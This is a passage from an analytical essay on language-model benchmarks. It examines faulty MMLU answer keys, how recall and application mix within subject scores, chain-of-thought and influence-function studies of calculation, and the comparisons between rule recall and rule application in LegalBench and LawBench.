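For the ten leading models, which averaged 59%, this gives a true accuracy of about 73%, close to the 71% they scored on the sound questions. For GPT-3, which scored 26%, it gives 26.4%, so GPT-3 really was close to guessing in college chemistry. Wrong answer keys can't explain its low scores in mathematics either, since the experts found two in their sample from elementary mathematics, one in high school mathematics and none in college mathematics.

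Models still score between about 55% and 65% in global facts, where 12 of the 100 questions are faulty. In several cases the checkers found reputable sources that contradicted each other, for example on how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013. These faults lower the highest score a model could reasonably get, but they account for only part of the 35 to 45 points that models miss.

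Gema and colleagues emphasize that removing faulty questions changes the ranking of models. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rises from eighth to joint first among the ten models. Its rank of 16th before the removal comes from a longer leaderboard, so it isn't comparable with joint first among the ten. Only 43 of the virology questions are sound, and the ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right, so a single question can move a model several places.

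The checkers did not always agree on whether a question was faulty. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.95 in college chemistry but 0.67 in virology, so the virology figure of 57% is less certain. The figures for larger subjects also have sampling error. The experts checked all 100 questions in college chemistry but only 100 of the 1,534 in professional law, so the true share of faulty law questions could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 25%.

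In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized the test, since a model that reasons correctly should choose a different answer when the key is wrong. But most of the faulty questions in both subjects have more than one correct option, so a model can choose the one marked correct without having seen the question before.

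Many models' answers can also help find bad questions. In their analysis of mostly small open models, Xie and colleagues estimated that 19.6% of the questions do not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The models averaged 17.1% on these questions, well below chance, and 64.5% on the rest. A wrong answer key would have this effect, because models that answer correctly would be marked wrong. Such questions are indeed especially common in virology and college chemistry, but they are also common in high school mathematics, where Gema and colleagues found almost no faults. A more likely reason in mathematics is that the wrong options include the results of typical mistakes, which models choose when they cannot do the calculation.

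### The mix of questions in a subject

Even with sound questions and plenty of them, a subject score combines recall and application in unknown proportions. Suppose a share w of the questions require recall, and that a model gets a share r of those right and a share p of the application questions. Its score is then

s = wr + (1 − w)p.

A model that gets 80% of recall questions and 40% of application questions right in every subject will score 76% in a subject where 90% of the questions require recall, and 52% in one where 30% do. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. An evaluator who knows only the subject score cannot work out the model's accuracy on each type of question, and MMLU's subject labels do not give the share of questions that require recall.

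One solution is to rate every question by what it demands of the solver. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rating guides. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. Eleven cover abilities such as quantitative reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people think. The last two cover how long a question takes and how unlikely it is to have appeared in books or online. Each guide describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three sample questions per level.

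The guide for logical reasoning comes closest to what this section calls application, since it covers matching rules or procedures to a problem and applying them. A question that asks for the name of a fallacy would presumably rate high on knowledge and low on logical reasoning. The Hardy–Weinberg problem would need at least moderate ratings for both natural science knowledge and quantitative reasoning. However, the knowledge scales measure more than recall, because they also include "conceptual understanding".

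Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people rated a sample and discussed their ratings until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus.

Unlike an ordinary subject score, a measure of ability based on the ratings does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues take the questions rated at least as high for that demand as for any other, and find the level at which the model would answer half of them correctly. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of these questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions to the test, the model's score would fall below 40%, but it would still answer about half of the questions at level 4.3 correctly.

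Zhou and colleagues compared benchmarks by these ratings and found that many measure more or less than their developers had claimed. A set of questions from Chinese civil service exams, meant to test logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of levels on many scales, so its overall score mixes knowledge and reasoning.

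The 15 models tested differed in ways that an overall score would not show. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Quantitative and logical reasoning were much stronger in reasoning models, including fairly small ones. A small reasoning model and a large non-reasoning model could therefore get similar scores on a mixed test for different reasons.

The ratings also help to predict which questions a language model will get right. Given one question that a language model got right and one that it got wrong, a simple statistical model based on the ratings identified which was which 84% of the time on average, where guessing would achieve 50%. On benchmarks that it had not seen in training, the figure was 75%. The scales therefore capture something real about difficulty, though less reliably on unfamiliar material. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the 18 scales to choose small sets of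 questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues did not rate the 57 subjects of the original MMLU, so their results don't show what share of a subject such as college biology is recall. Someone could apply the same guides to each subject. Matched pairs of questions, with one testing recall of a rule and the other testing its application, would separate the two more directly.

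### Correlation between subjects

Models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others. Across the 4,272 models that Xie and colleagues analyzed, the correlation between scores in two subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. A high score in sociology, for example, is therefore mostly a sign that a model is good in general, and only slightly a sign that it is especially good at sociology.

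Scores in two subjects can be highly correlated even when the gap between them is large. If three models score 50%, 60% and 70% in marketing and 20%, 30% and 40% in abstract algebra, the correlation is perfect, although each model scores 30 points lower in algebra. The correlation only shows that the models rank in the same order in both subjects.

The correlations are probably stronger than they would be among similar models, because these models range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters and a much weaker model tends to do worse at everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged four to fourteen but not among ten-year-olds. Most of the models are also variants of a few originals, so they are far from 4,272 independent cases.

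Xie and colleagues use the correlations to improve the estimates for individual subjects. They start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = e^(aθ + d) / (1 + e^(aθ + d)).

Here θ is a language model's ability in the subject, d is how easy the question is, and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question with a = 0 gives no information about ability. The 19.6% of questions mentioned above are those with an estimated a of zero.

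With only about 100 questions, an estimate of θ for one subject is imprecise. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate all 56 subjects together (they leave out MMLU's "miscellaneous" subject), along with a general ability for each language model. Their method adds a penalty when the pattern of abilities across models in a subject is far from the pattern of general abilities. The penalty can range from zero, which estimates each subject separately, to a size so large that all subjects share the same abilities. They chose a strength between these extremes by checking how well different values predicted held-back answers. In simulations with 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions, this method was more accurate overall than either extreme.

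For most subjects, the resulting order of models was almost the same as the general order. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| College medicine | 0.997 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.936 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.901 |
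| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

The figures near 1 are partly a product of the method, which pulls every subject toward the general pattern. The low figures are more interesting because they persist despite that pull. Some may be noise. College mathematics has only 100 questions, and if most small models are nearly guessing, their ranking will be close to random. But noise alone would not make college mathematics, high school mathematics, high school physics and college physics all depart from the general pattern in the same direction, as they did. Some models seem to be better or worse at quantitative work than their general ability would suggest.

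Treating all 56 subjects as one ability would hide such differences. When Xie and colleagues tried this, 271 models fell more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. The models that fell furthest had done especially well on certain questions in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics.

The milder pooling they recommend has a similar drawback for studying recall and application. It makes a typical model's subject scores more precise by assuming that the model's strengths resemble those of other models. That assumption would be wrong for a model that had learned a subject's rules unusually well but could not apply them, and pooling would make that model look more ordinary than it is.

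## Why were calculation subjects harder than subjects answered from memory?

Sampling error and wrong answer keys can't explain GPT-3's low scores in calculation subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues conjectured that GPT-3 learned facts and rules more readily than procedures, but did not test this. Later research bears on three possible explanations. A model that answers directly may run out of steps before it finishes a calculation. Models may learn procedures from training text differently from how they learn facts. Recall and reasoning may also depend on different processing inside the model.

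### Running out of steps

To calculate ((17 − 9) × 6 + 12) ÷ 5, a person would work out 17 − 9 = 8, then 8 × 6 = 48, then 48 + 12 = 60, and then 60 ÷ 5 = 12. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the steps have to happen in order. Computer scientists call this *serial* computation.

A model that answers directly must do all four steps in a single pass, which it may manage here but not in a much longer calculation. With a chain of thought, it can first write "17 − 9 = 8", so the next step is only 8 × 6.

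Naming the capital of Australia doesn't require a sequence of steps. If calculation was hard because models had too few steps to work out the answer, a chain of thought should help a lot with calculation and very little with recall.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, found roughly this pattern in models that predate today's reasoning models. Among 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. The table shows how much the chain of thought raised accuracy on average.

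| Kind of task | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic (such as sorting words or finding a shortest path) | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other kinds together | 0.7 |

Several of the largest gains outside the first three rows came from tasks that also involve combining results in order. One was MMLU's Moral Scenarios, where the model has to make two separate judgments and then choose the one answer letter that matches both.

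These averages come from papers that used different models and prompts, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own comparison of 14 models on 20 datasets. The biggest gain was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% with direct answers to 85.4% with a chain of thought, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 95.8%. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, GPT-4o rose only from 86.5% to 89.7%.

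MMLU mixes calculation questions with other kinds, so Sprague and colleagues split them by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This worked as well as a classifier they trained on the words in each question and response. For GPT-4o, a chain of thought raised the overall score by 4.2 points, and 2.4 of those points came from the 10.3% of questions where an equals sign appeared. Accuracy on these questions therefore rose by about 2.4/0.103 = 23 points, compared with about two points on the rest.

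Sprague and colleagues report that as much as 95% of the MMLU gain from writing out steps came from questions with an equals sign, but this figure is near the top of the range for the 14 models. The median was about 62%. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, only 10% for Llama 2 7B, and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, which did slightly worse on the other questions when it wrote out its steps. On MMLU-Pro, which has far more calculation, the share was about 80% or higher for 13 of the 14 models.

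The equals sign is a rough marker of calculation, partly because it depends on what the model writes, but it can be more precise than a subject label. For example, the Hardy–Weinberg problem from college biology would probably count as calculation, since most solvers would write q² = 1/400, while a biology question about the parts of a cell would not.

Scores in individual subjects also changed a lot. In elementary mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.8% when it answered directly and 88.4% with a chain of thought. In high school mathematics, its score rose from 39.6% to 71.5%. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it must already have learned much of what these questions require, even though its direct answers did not show this.

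A chain of thought also gives a model more computation, so these gains alone don't prove that the order of the steps caused them. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. But extra computation of any kind should also help with common sense and recall, where the gains were small.

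Writing out steps also doesn't help a model much if it can't do the individual steps. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test where guessing would give 25%, nine models with example questions in their prompts scored between 20% and 27%, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. Models have since become very good at GPQA, so the lack of benefit in 2024 doesn't mean that written reasoning can't help with those questions.

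### Making a plan and carrying it out

A chain of thought could help a model work out which calculation a problem needs, which Sprague and colleagues call *planning*, or do that calculation, which they call *execution*. In one of their examples, Courtney says that there were 48 people, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. Taking 20% off 48 to get 38.4 is a planning error, even though the arithmetic is correct. An execution error would be dividing 48 by 1.2 and getting 36.

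To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models write their plan in a formal language. The plan was a short Python program for mathematics and a list of logical formulas for logic. In one condition the model then answered immediately, and in another it worked through the plan in writing. In a third, ordinary software ran the plan and produced the answer. The table compares these conditions with plain direct answering and chain of thought for GPT-4o Mini.

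| Dataset | Direct answer | Plan, then direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan, then chain of thought | Plan run by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.8% | 39.3% | 94.2% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 12.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 70.4% |
| ContextHub (simpler deductive logic) | 44.3% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 63.2% | 90.7% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 64.0% | 63.5% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 62.6% |

On GSM8K, writing a plan before answering directly raised GPT-4o Mini's accuracy by less than seven points, and working through the plan in writing raised it by another 53. Most of the plans must have been right, because the software got 90.5% of the answers correct by running them. So on at least 57% of all the problems, GPT-4o Mini could write a working plan but failed when answering directly. It usually couldn't carry out the plan in a single pass.

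This doesn't show that the model has a plan ready when it answers directly, because writing a program, which is a series of written steps, may help it find one. But even with the program already written, the model usually failed to give the right number straight away.

GSM8K-Hard, which uses the same problems as GSM8K with larger numbers, shows why software can do better than a chain of thought. If Courtney had reported 7,415,628 people, the plan would still be to divide by 1.2, but a model that writes out the division would have many more digits to get right. Python gives the correct answer, 6,179,690. From GSM8K to GSM8K-Hard, GPT-4o Mini's accuracy fell by 42 points with a chain of thought and by 20 points when software ran the plan. Python's arithmetic doesn't get worse with numbers of this size, so the 20-point drop must have another cause. The larger numbers may have led the model to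 write worse plans or made some problems strange enough to misread.

The software did not always do better than a chain of thought. On ordinary GSM8K, where the problems use small numbers, a chain of thought was slightly better. On FOLIO, about a quarter of GPT-4o Mini's plans would not run, usually because the model made a mistake in the formal language, and Sprague and colleagues replaced those answers with random guesses. Software removes execution errors only if the model can write a plan that runs.

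An application question requires both planning and execution. In the law question about the ricochet, for example, nearly all of the difficulty is in deciding which legal definition fits the facts, and there is almost nothing to calculate afterward. Software would not help much with that decision, and neither would written steps if a chain of thought mainly improves execution. This could be one reason why law scores have improved less than mathematics scores.

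### Following chains of unfamiliar rules

School mathematics uses rules that models have seen many times in training. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, instead tested rules that no model could already know. Their benchmark, RuleWorld, contains millions of invented rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". The prompt contains a question and a large set of these rules, so the model has to find and apply the relevant ones but doesn't have to recall them from training.

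Some questions require one rule, while others have several independent sub-questions, with up to eight rules in total. The hardest kind requires a chain of two to four steps. For example, one rule might be that a happy person is sent to the forest, and another that anyone entering it catches fire. To work out what happens to a happy person, the model has to use the first rule's conclusion to find the second rule. The table gives accuracy when the rules were in formal logic.

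| Kind of question | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 rules | Qwen2.5-7B, 1,000 rules | GPT-5.5, 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 82% | 80% | 98% |
| Independent sub-questions | 60% | 42% | 86% |
| Chain of two to four steps | 20% | 11% | 35% |

Accuracy fell as the set of rules grew, and it fell much more as questions required more steps. With rules in formal logic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find and apply a single rule almost every time, but it got about a third of the chains right. With rules in ordinary English, it scored 80% on single rules, 91% on independent sub-questions and 47% on chains. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on chains, scoring 51% in formal logic and 64% in English, but they were also its weakest type of question.

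In a chain, each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake spoils everything after it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a four-step chain correctly only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The number of rules can't explain why chains were harder, because questions with independent parts can use up to eight rules and were still much easier.

Part of the problem is finding the right rule. When Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 only the rules each question needed, the models averaged between 74% and 90% across all question types. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, they averaged between 46% and 67%. A chain question mentions only the starting point, so its wording gives no clue to the later rules. Yu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to search the rules again before each new step, and it got about 71% of the chains right with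 1,000 rules. It had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because it was trained on questions of the same kind, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing which rule comes next.

An MMLU question differs because the model has to supply the rule itself, but knowing a rule is still different from applying it. A model may know every rule that a problem requires and fail to pick the right one at some step.

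### What models learn from their training text

The shortage of steps can't fully explain GPT-3's weakness. In 2020, GPT-3 got (1 + 1) × 2 wrong, although the calculation has only two steps and should fit in a single pass. GPT-3 may not have learned the procedure well, and a model can only learn a procedure from its training text.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which parts of that text contribute to a model's answers. The most direct method would be to remove one document from the training data, train the model again from the beginning, and check whether its answer changes. This would be far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. They used an approximation from statistics, called an *influence function*, which estimates the result without retraining:

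influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer. L measures how badly the model predicts document x. ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Roughly, a document has a high influence score if learning to predict it better would also make the answer more probable. Documents that make the answer less probable have negative scores.

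Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Scoring every training document for even one question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they scored a sample of 5 million passages of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The factual questions asked for facts such as the height of the tallest mountain and the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. The mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, the solution of a simple equation, or the result of two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions.

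The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 passages that most influenced the model. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, probably because the larger model's factual questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. They counted an answer as found even when its parts were in separate passages, such as "7 − 4 = 3" in one and "3 × 7 = 21" in another.

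This difference may exist because the sample didn't contain the mathematical answers. The researchers checked this and, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, found passages that contained a step of the solution but were not among the 500 most influential. They found far fewer such passages for slopes and equations, so the check is much stronger for arithmetic.

Mathematical questions also tended to share their influential passages. A passage that strongly influenced one slope problem usually had a strong influence on others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly didn't share influential passages, which makes sense because a passage about Mount Everest doesn't help answer a question about the Beinecke Library. To rule out that the slope problems merely looked alike, Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with similarly worded questions that needed no reasoning, and the relationship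 mostly disappeared. They found that some of it came from how the steps were laid out.

Many of the influential passages showed how to solve the problem. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's 100 most influential passages included a passage that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) as part of finding the equation of a line, and it contains none of the numbers in the question. Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the most influential passages as in the training text overall. They were also overrepresented among the passages with the most negative influence, so adding more of them would not necessarily improve every answer.

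The natural interpretation is that models retrieve facts from passages that state them, but learn mathematical procedures from many passages that demonstrate them. This would help explain why GPT-3 could recite PEMDAS but not reliably follow it. A model can learn the words from passages that spell out the acronym, but to learn to use the rule, it probably needs a lot of text in which people evaluate expressions with parentheses.

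However, the study does not show that procedures are harder to learn than facts. Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that each model could already solve at least 80% of the time, so they explain something about how models succeed at calculation, but much less about why an earlier model failed. They did not examine GPT-3 or its training data.

Ruis and colleagues also discuss the opposite interpretation, that models do retrieve mathematical answers, but from documents so rare that the sample missed them. They consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers, and I think the shared influence of the slope passages is good evidence for their view. Their method also ignores the later training that turned the models into chatbots, and it accounts for only some of each model's parameters. It relies on an approximation too, although in a separate test, removing high-influence documents and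 retraining a model reduced its accuracy more than removing random ones.

### Signals inside the model

The third explanation is that models use their layers differently for recall and reasoning. Earlier research had linked the lower and middle layers to stored facts, and the upper layers to some kinds of arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (not the group that built MMLU-Pro) looked for such differences across whole benchmarks in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026). They sorted 24 benchmarks into eight that mostly require knowledge and 16 that mostly require reasoning. The reasoning group includes tests of common sense and reading comprehension as well as calculation.

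The researchers tested 16 models on the benchmarks but examined the internal signals only in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The clearest difference appeared on four multiple-choice benchmarks. SciQ (school science) and BioMixQA (biomedicine) represented knowledge, and MathQA and LogiQA represented reasoning. For each question, they recorded the numbers that each layer produced just before the model would have answered. They then trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to predict the correct option from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training set, the layer contains information about the correct answer in an easily readable form.

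The probe worked better on the knowledge benchmarks. The table compares its best result for Qwen2.5-7B with always choosing the most common correct letter.

| Benchmark | Type | Probe's gain over the most common letter |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 points |

In the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B, the probe did little better on the reasoning benchmarks than always choosing the most common letter. The knowledge and reasoning questions originally came with different instructions, but the contrast remained when the researchers gave both the same instructions.

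We would expect this if a model can retrieve a fact before it writes anything but has to work out a calculation in writing. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.6% on MathQA with the standard prompt and 83.3% with a chain of thought, but about 94% on SciQ either way. However, the probe's results may just reflect how many questions the model can answer. A layer can't contain a correct answer that the model hasn't found, and without written steps, small models find far more correct answers on SciQ than on MathQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between BioMixQA and LogiQA is also only four points, so SciQ accounts for most of the contrast.

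A second signal was the similarity between a model's internal numbers for a question paired with its correct answer and for the same question paired with a wrong one. This similarity was higher on the reasoning benchmarks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the answer options could explain this. Wrong options in a mathematics test are often numbers close to the right one, while those in a science quiz often name entirely different things.

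Other signals did not separate recall from reasoning. The share of near-zero numbers in each layer did not differ significantly between the knowledge and reasoning groups, although individual benchmarks differed noticeably in the lower layers. Much of that variation depended on how the prompt happened to end, and it shrank when every prompt ended with "Answer:". The spread of the model's attention over the text fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones, but it did so on SciQ as well as on MathQA and LogiQA, so the fluctuation is a sign of error rather than of reasoning.

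All of these findings are correlations. Wang and colleagues did not change or disable individual layers to see which abilities suffered, as they would need to do to show that a particular layer carries out recall or calculation. The strongest models are also much larger and have had far more training in reasoning, so they may work differently.

The study's test scores are easier to interpret. A chain of thought raised the average reasoning score in 14 of the 16 models, with a median gain of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median change in the knowledge score was 0.001, which was not statistically significant. Many of these models are newer than the ones Sprague and colleagues tested, so the earlier pattern was not limited to models from 2023 and 2024.

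Wang and colleagues also tested whether models derive their answers. In questions given to six models, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right choice. A solver who had calculated the answer would notice that it was missing. Accuracy fell in every comparison, on MathQA as well as SciQ, by a median of 34.6 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The models seem to rely partly on recognizing a plausible option, even in mathematics. The drop may also reflect a bias against "none of the above", since it is often wrong in ordinary tests. A chain of thought reduced the drop for some models on MathQA but did not remove it.

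### Mathematical ability in late 2026

AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The researcher Sophie Huiberts described the conjecture in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* as one of the two big open problems in optimization. It held that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners of a flat-sided shape, even in very high dimensions. On an ordinary cube, for example, the path needs at most three edges. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof.

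Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026) attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to reasoning in writing. The study tested models without written reasoning and estimated how long people take to do tasks that the models get right half the time. For models such as GPT-5.5, that was about three minutes, according to the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026), which presented the study. The tests came from 43 benchmarks and included some recall questions, so the figure doesn't measure reasoning alone.

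Three minutes is far more than (1 + 1) × 2 requires, so models have also improved at answering in a single pass, though more slowly than with written reasoning. Redwood Research compares its results with an earlier estimate for software tasks, where models could write out their reasoning. In that estimate, the length of task they could handle doubled every 182 days. Without written reasoning, doubling took about twice as long. The comparison is approximate because the two estimates use different kinds of task.

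The conjecture from 2020 was about how GPT-3 learned, so the success of later models can't refute it. The Hirsch result does refute a stronger claim that people might infer from the conjecture, namely that language models can learn to state rules but not to carry out long and difficult procedures.

The conjecture also assumes that GPT-3 had not learned the procedures. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only direct answers, which can't distinguish a procedure that GPT-3 had never learned from one that it could not finish in a single pass. For later models, the single-pass limit was clearly a large part of the gap, since Llama 3.1 8B gained over 40 points in elementary mathematics just by writing out its steps. For GPT-3, both problems probably contributed. Many of the exam questions needed several steps in a row, but a calculation as short as (1 + 1) × 2 did not, so the original conjecture is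 still the more plausible explanation for errors on calculations that short.

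## Is applying a rule always harder than recalling it?

GPT-3 could recite a rule of arithmetic that it did not reliably follow, but in law, applying rules looks easier than recalling them. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on legal tasks, and GPT-4 scored 59.2 on recalling rules but 89.9 on reaching the right conclusion under a rule. However, much of this gap comes from differences between the tasks.

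### The four steps of legal reasoning

American lawyers often break a legal problem into four steps: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and reaching a conclusion. LegalBench tests each step separately.

| Step | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the issue | Someone writes on a legal forum that social services want a year of their bank records. Does the post concern public benefits? | Yes |
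| Recalling the rule | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a group) in US federal court? | Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy |
| Applying the rule | Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Explain whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs the contract. | The Code, because it governs sales of goods and a bike is a good |
| Reaching the conclusion | Which of the two governs Alice's contract? | The Uniform Commercial Code |

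The last two steps, conclusion and application, use the same 12 tasks. Conclusion is graded only on the outcome. For application, the model also has to explain its answer, and a person with legal training grades the explanation on two criteria. The explanation is *correct* if it contains no errors of law, fact, logic or arithmetic, and it contains *analysis* if it makes the necessary inferences, such as that a bike is a good.

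| Step | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the issue | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Recalling the rule | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Applying the rule: correctness | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Applying the rule: analysis | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| Reaching the conclusion | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |

These models are long out of date, but all three scored lower on recall than on conclusions or on correctness in application.

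### Why the LegalBench scores are hard to compare

The prompt for a conclusion task always includes the rule. In the contract task, the rule is that the Code governs sales of movable things, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. The model only has to recognize that a bike is a movable thing. In a recall task, the model has to supply the rule from memory.

The recall tasks also cover different rules from the application tasks. The recall tasks include citizenship law in various countries and New York's ethical rules for judges, while the application tasks cover topics such as contracts, trademarks and evidence. GPT-4's scores therefore don't show that it could apply rules it couldn't recall.

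The averages also depend heavily on which tasks Guha and colleagues included. GPT-4's scores on the five recall tasks were:

| Recall task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on judicial ethics | 78.3 |
| Open questions about legal rules | 72.0 |
| Judging whether a citation is right | 71.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions on citizenship law | 59.3 |
| Supplying the citation for a quotation | 15.1 |

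Without the last task, the average would be 70.2. Half of the 12 conclusion tasks test a single rule, *diversity jurisdiction*, which lets a US federal court hear a dispute between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. GPT-4 averaged 96.8 on those six tasks and 83.1 on the other six. Leaving out the citation task and the diversity tasks would shrink the gap between recall and conclusions from 31 points to 13. That selection is no fairer than the original one, but the size of the gap depends on which tasks are included.

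The scoring also differs. Many conclusion tasks have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing earns about half the points, and a model can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. In one case, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly concluded that the federal court had no jurisdiction, because the amount was too small. But it also wrote that the parties were "not diverse because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", when being from different states makes them diverse. The conclusion gets full credit even though the explanation counts as incorrect.

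Such errors can be common. In the most complex diversity task, GPT-3.5 scored 77.3 for its conclusions, but the grader found only 2 of 30 explanations correct. Conclusion scores can therefore greatly overstate how well a model applies a rule.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better on LegalBench. As of October 2026, the best ones scored about 92% on both issue-spotting and conclusions, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). The top score on rhetorical analysis, which includes identifying the purpose of a judge's question, was 84%. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, 88.56%. None of these figures measures rule recall separately, so they don't show whether models still score lower on it.

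Recall questions can also require some interpretation. For a question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, the expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Vals AI reports that Llama 3.1 answered Rule 5, which covers the papers the parties file later. Both rules concern notice, so Llama 3.1 may have misinterpreted the question rather than failed to recall the rules.

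Rules can be hard to apply even when a model has them at hand. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tests models on scenarios with a set of 200 complex rules, and the highest score for answers was 53.83, from GPT-5.5. The benchmark's "rule recall" is the share of the necessary rules that a response cites, not a measure of whether the model can state them from memory. Kimi-K2.6 often cited the right rules without applying them well, with the highest rule recall, at 72.92%, but a score of 32.50 for its answers.

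Models also do much worse when they have to find the law themselves. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), AI agents research questions across many areas of US law, and the leader in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 55.77%. The task differs from anything in LegalBench, so the lower score can't be attributed to recall alone. But the result suggests that high scores on LegalBench's conclusion tasks are a poor guide to legal work where nobody supplies the rule.

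### Chinese law

Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) built LawBench, a set of 20 tasks on Chinese law, and sorted the tasks into memorizing, understanding and applying. These are the first three levels of a simplified version of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. GPT-4's scores average 35.3 on the two memorizing tasks and 54.0 on the eight applying tasks, which seems to agree with LegalBench.

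But these averages combine scores that measure different things. In one memorizing task, the model has to recite an article of law from its number. GPT-4's score of 15.38 reflects how closely its wording matched the official text, not the share of articles it knew, so a good paraphrase would lose points. In one applying task, the model has to calculate the money involved in a crime. GPT-4 scored 77.6%, but an answer counted as correct if any number in it matched the right amount.

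Two other tasks allow a much fairer comparison because both use four-option questions from the same collection, JEC-QA, and are scored by accuracy. One tests basic legal knowledge, and the other tests case analysis.

| Model | Legal knowledge | Case analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 48.6% |
| InternLM-Chat | 40.4% | 34.2% |
| ChatGPT | 36.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen-Chat | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| ChatLaw-13B | 28.4% | 28.8% |

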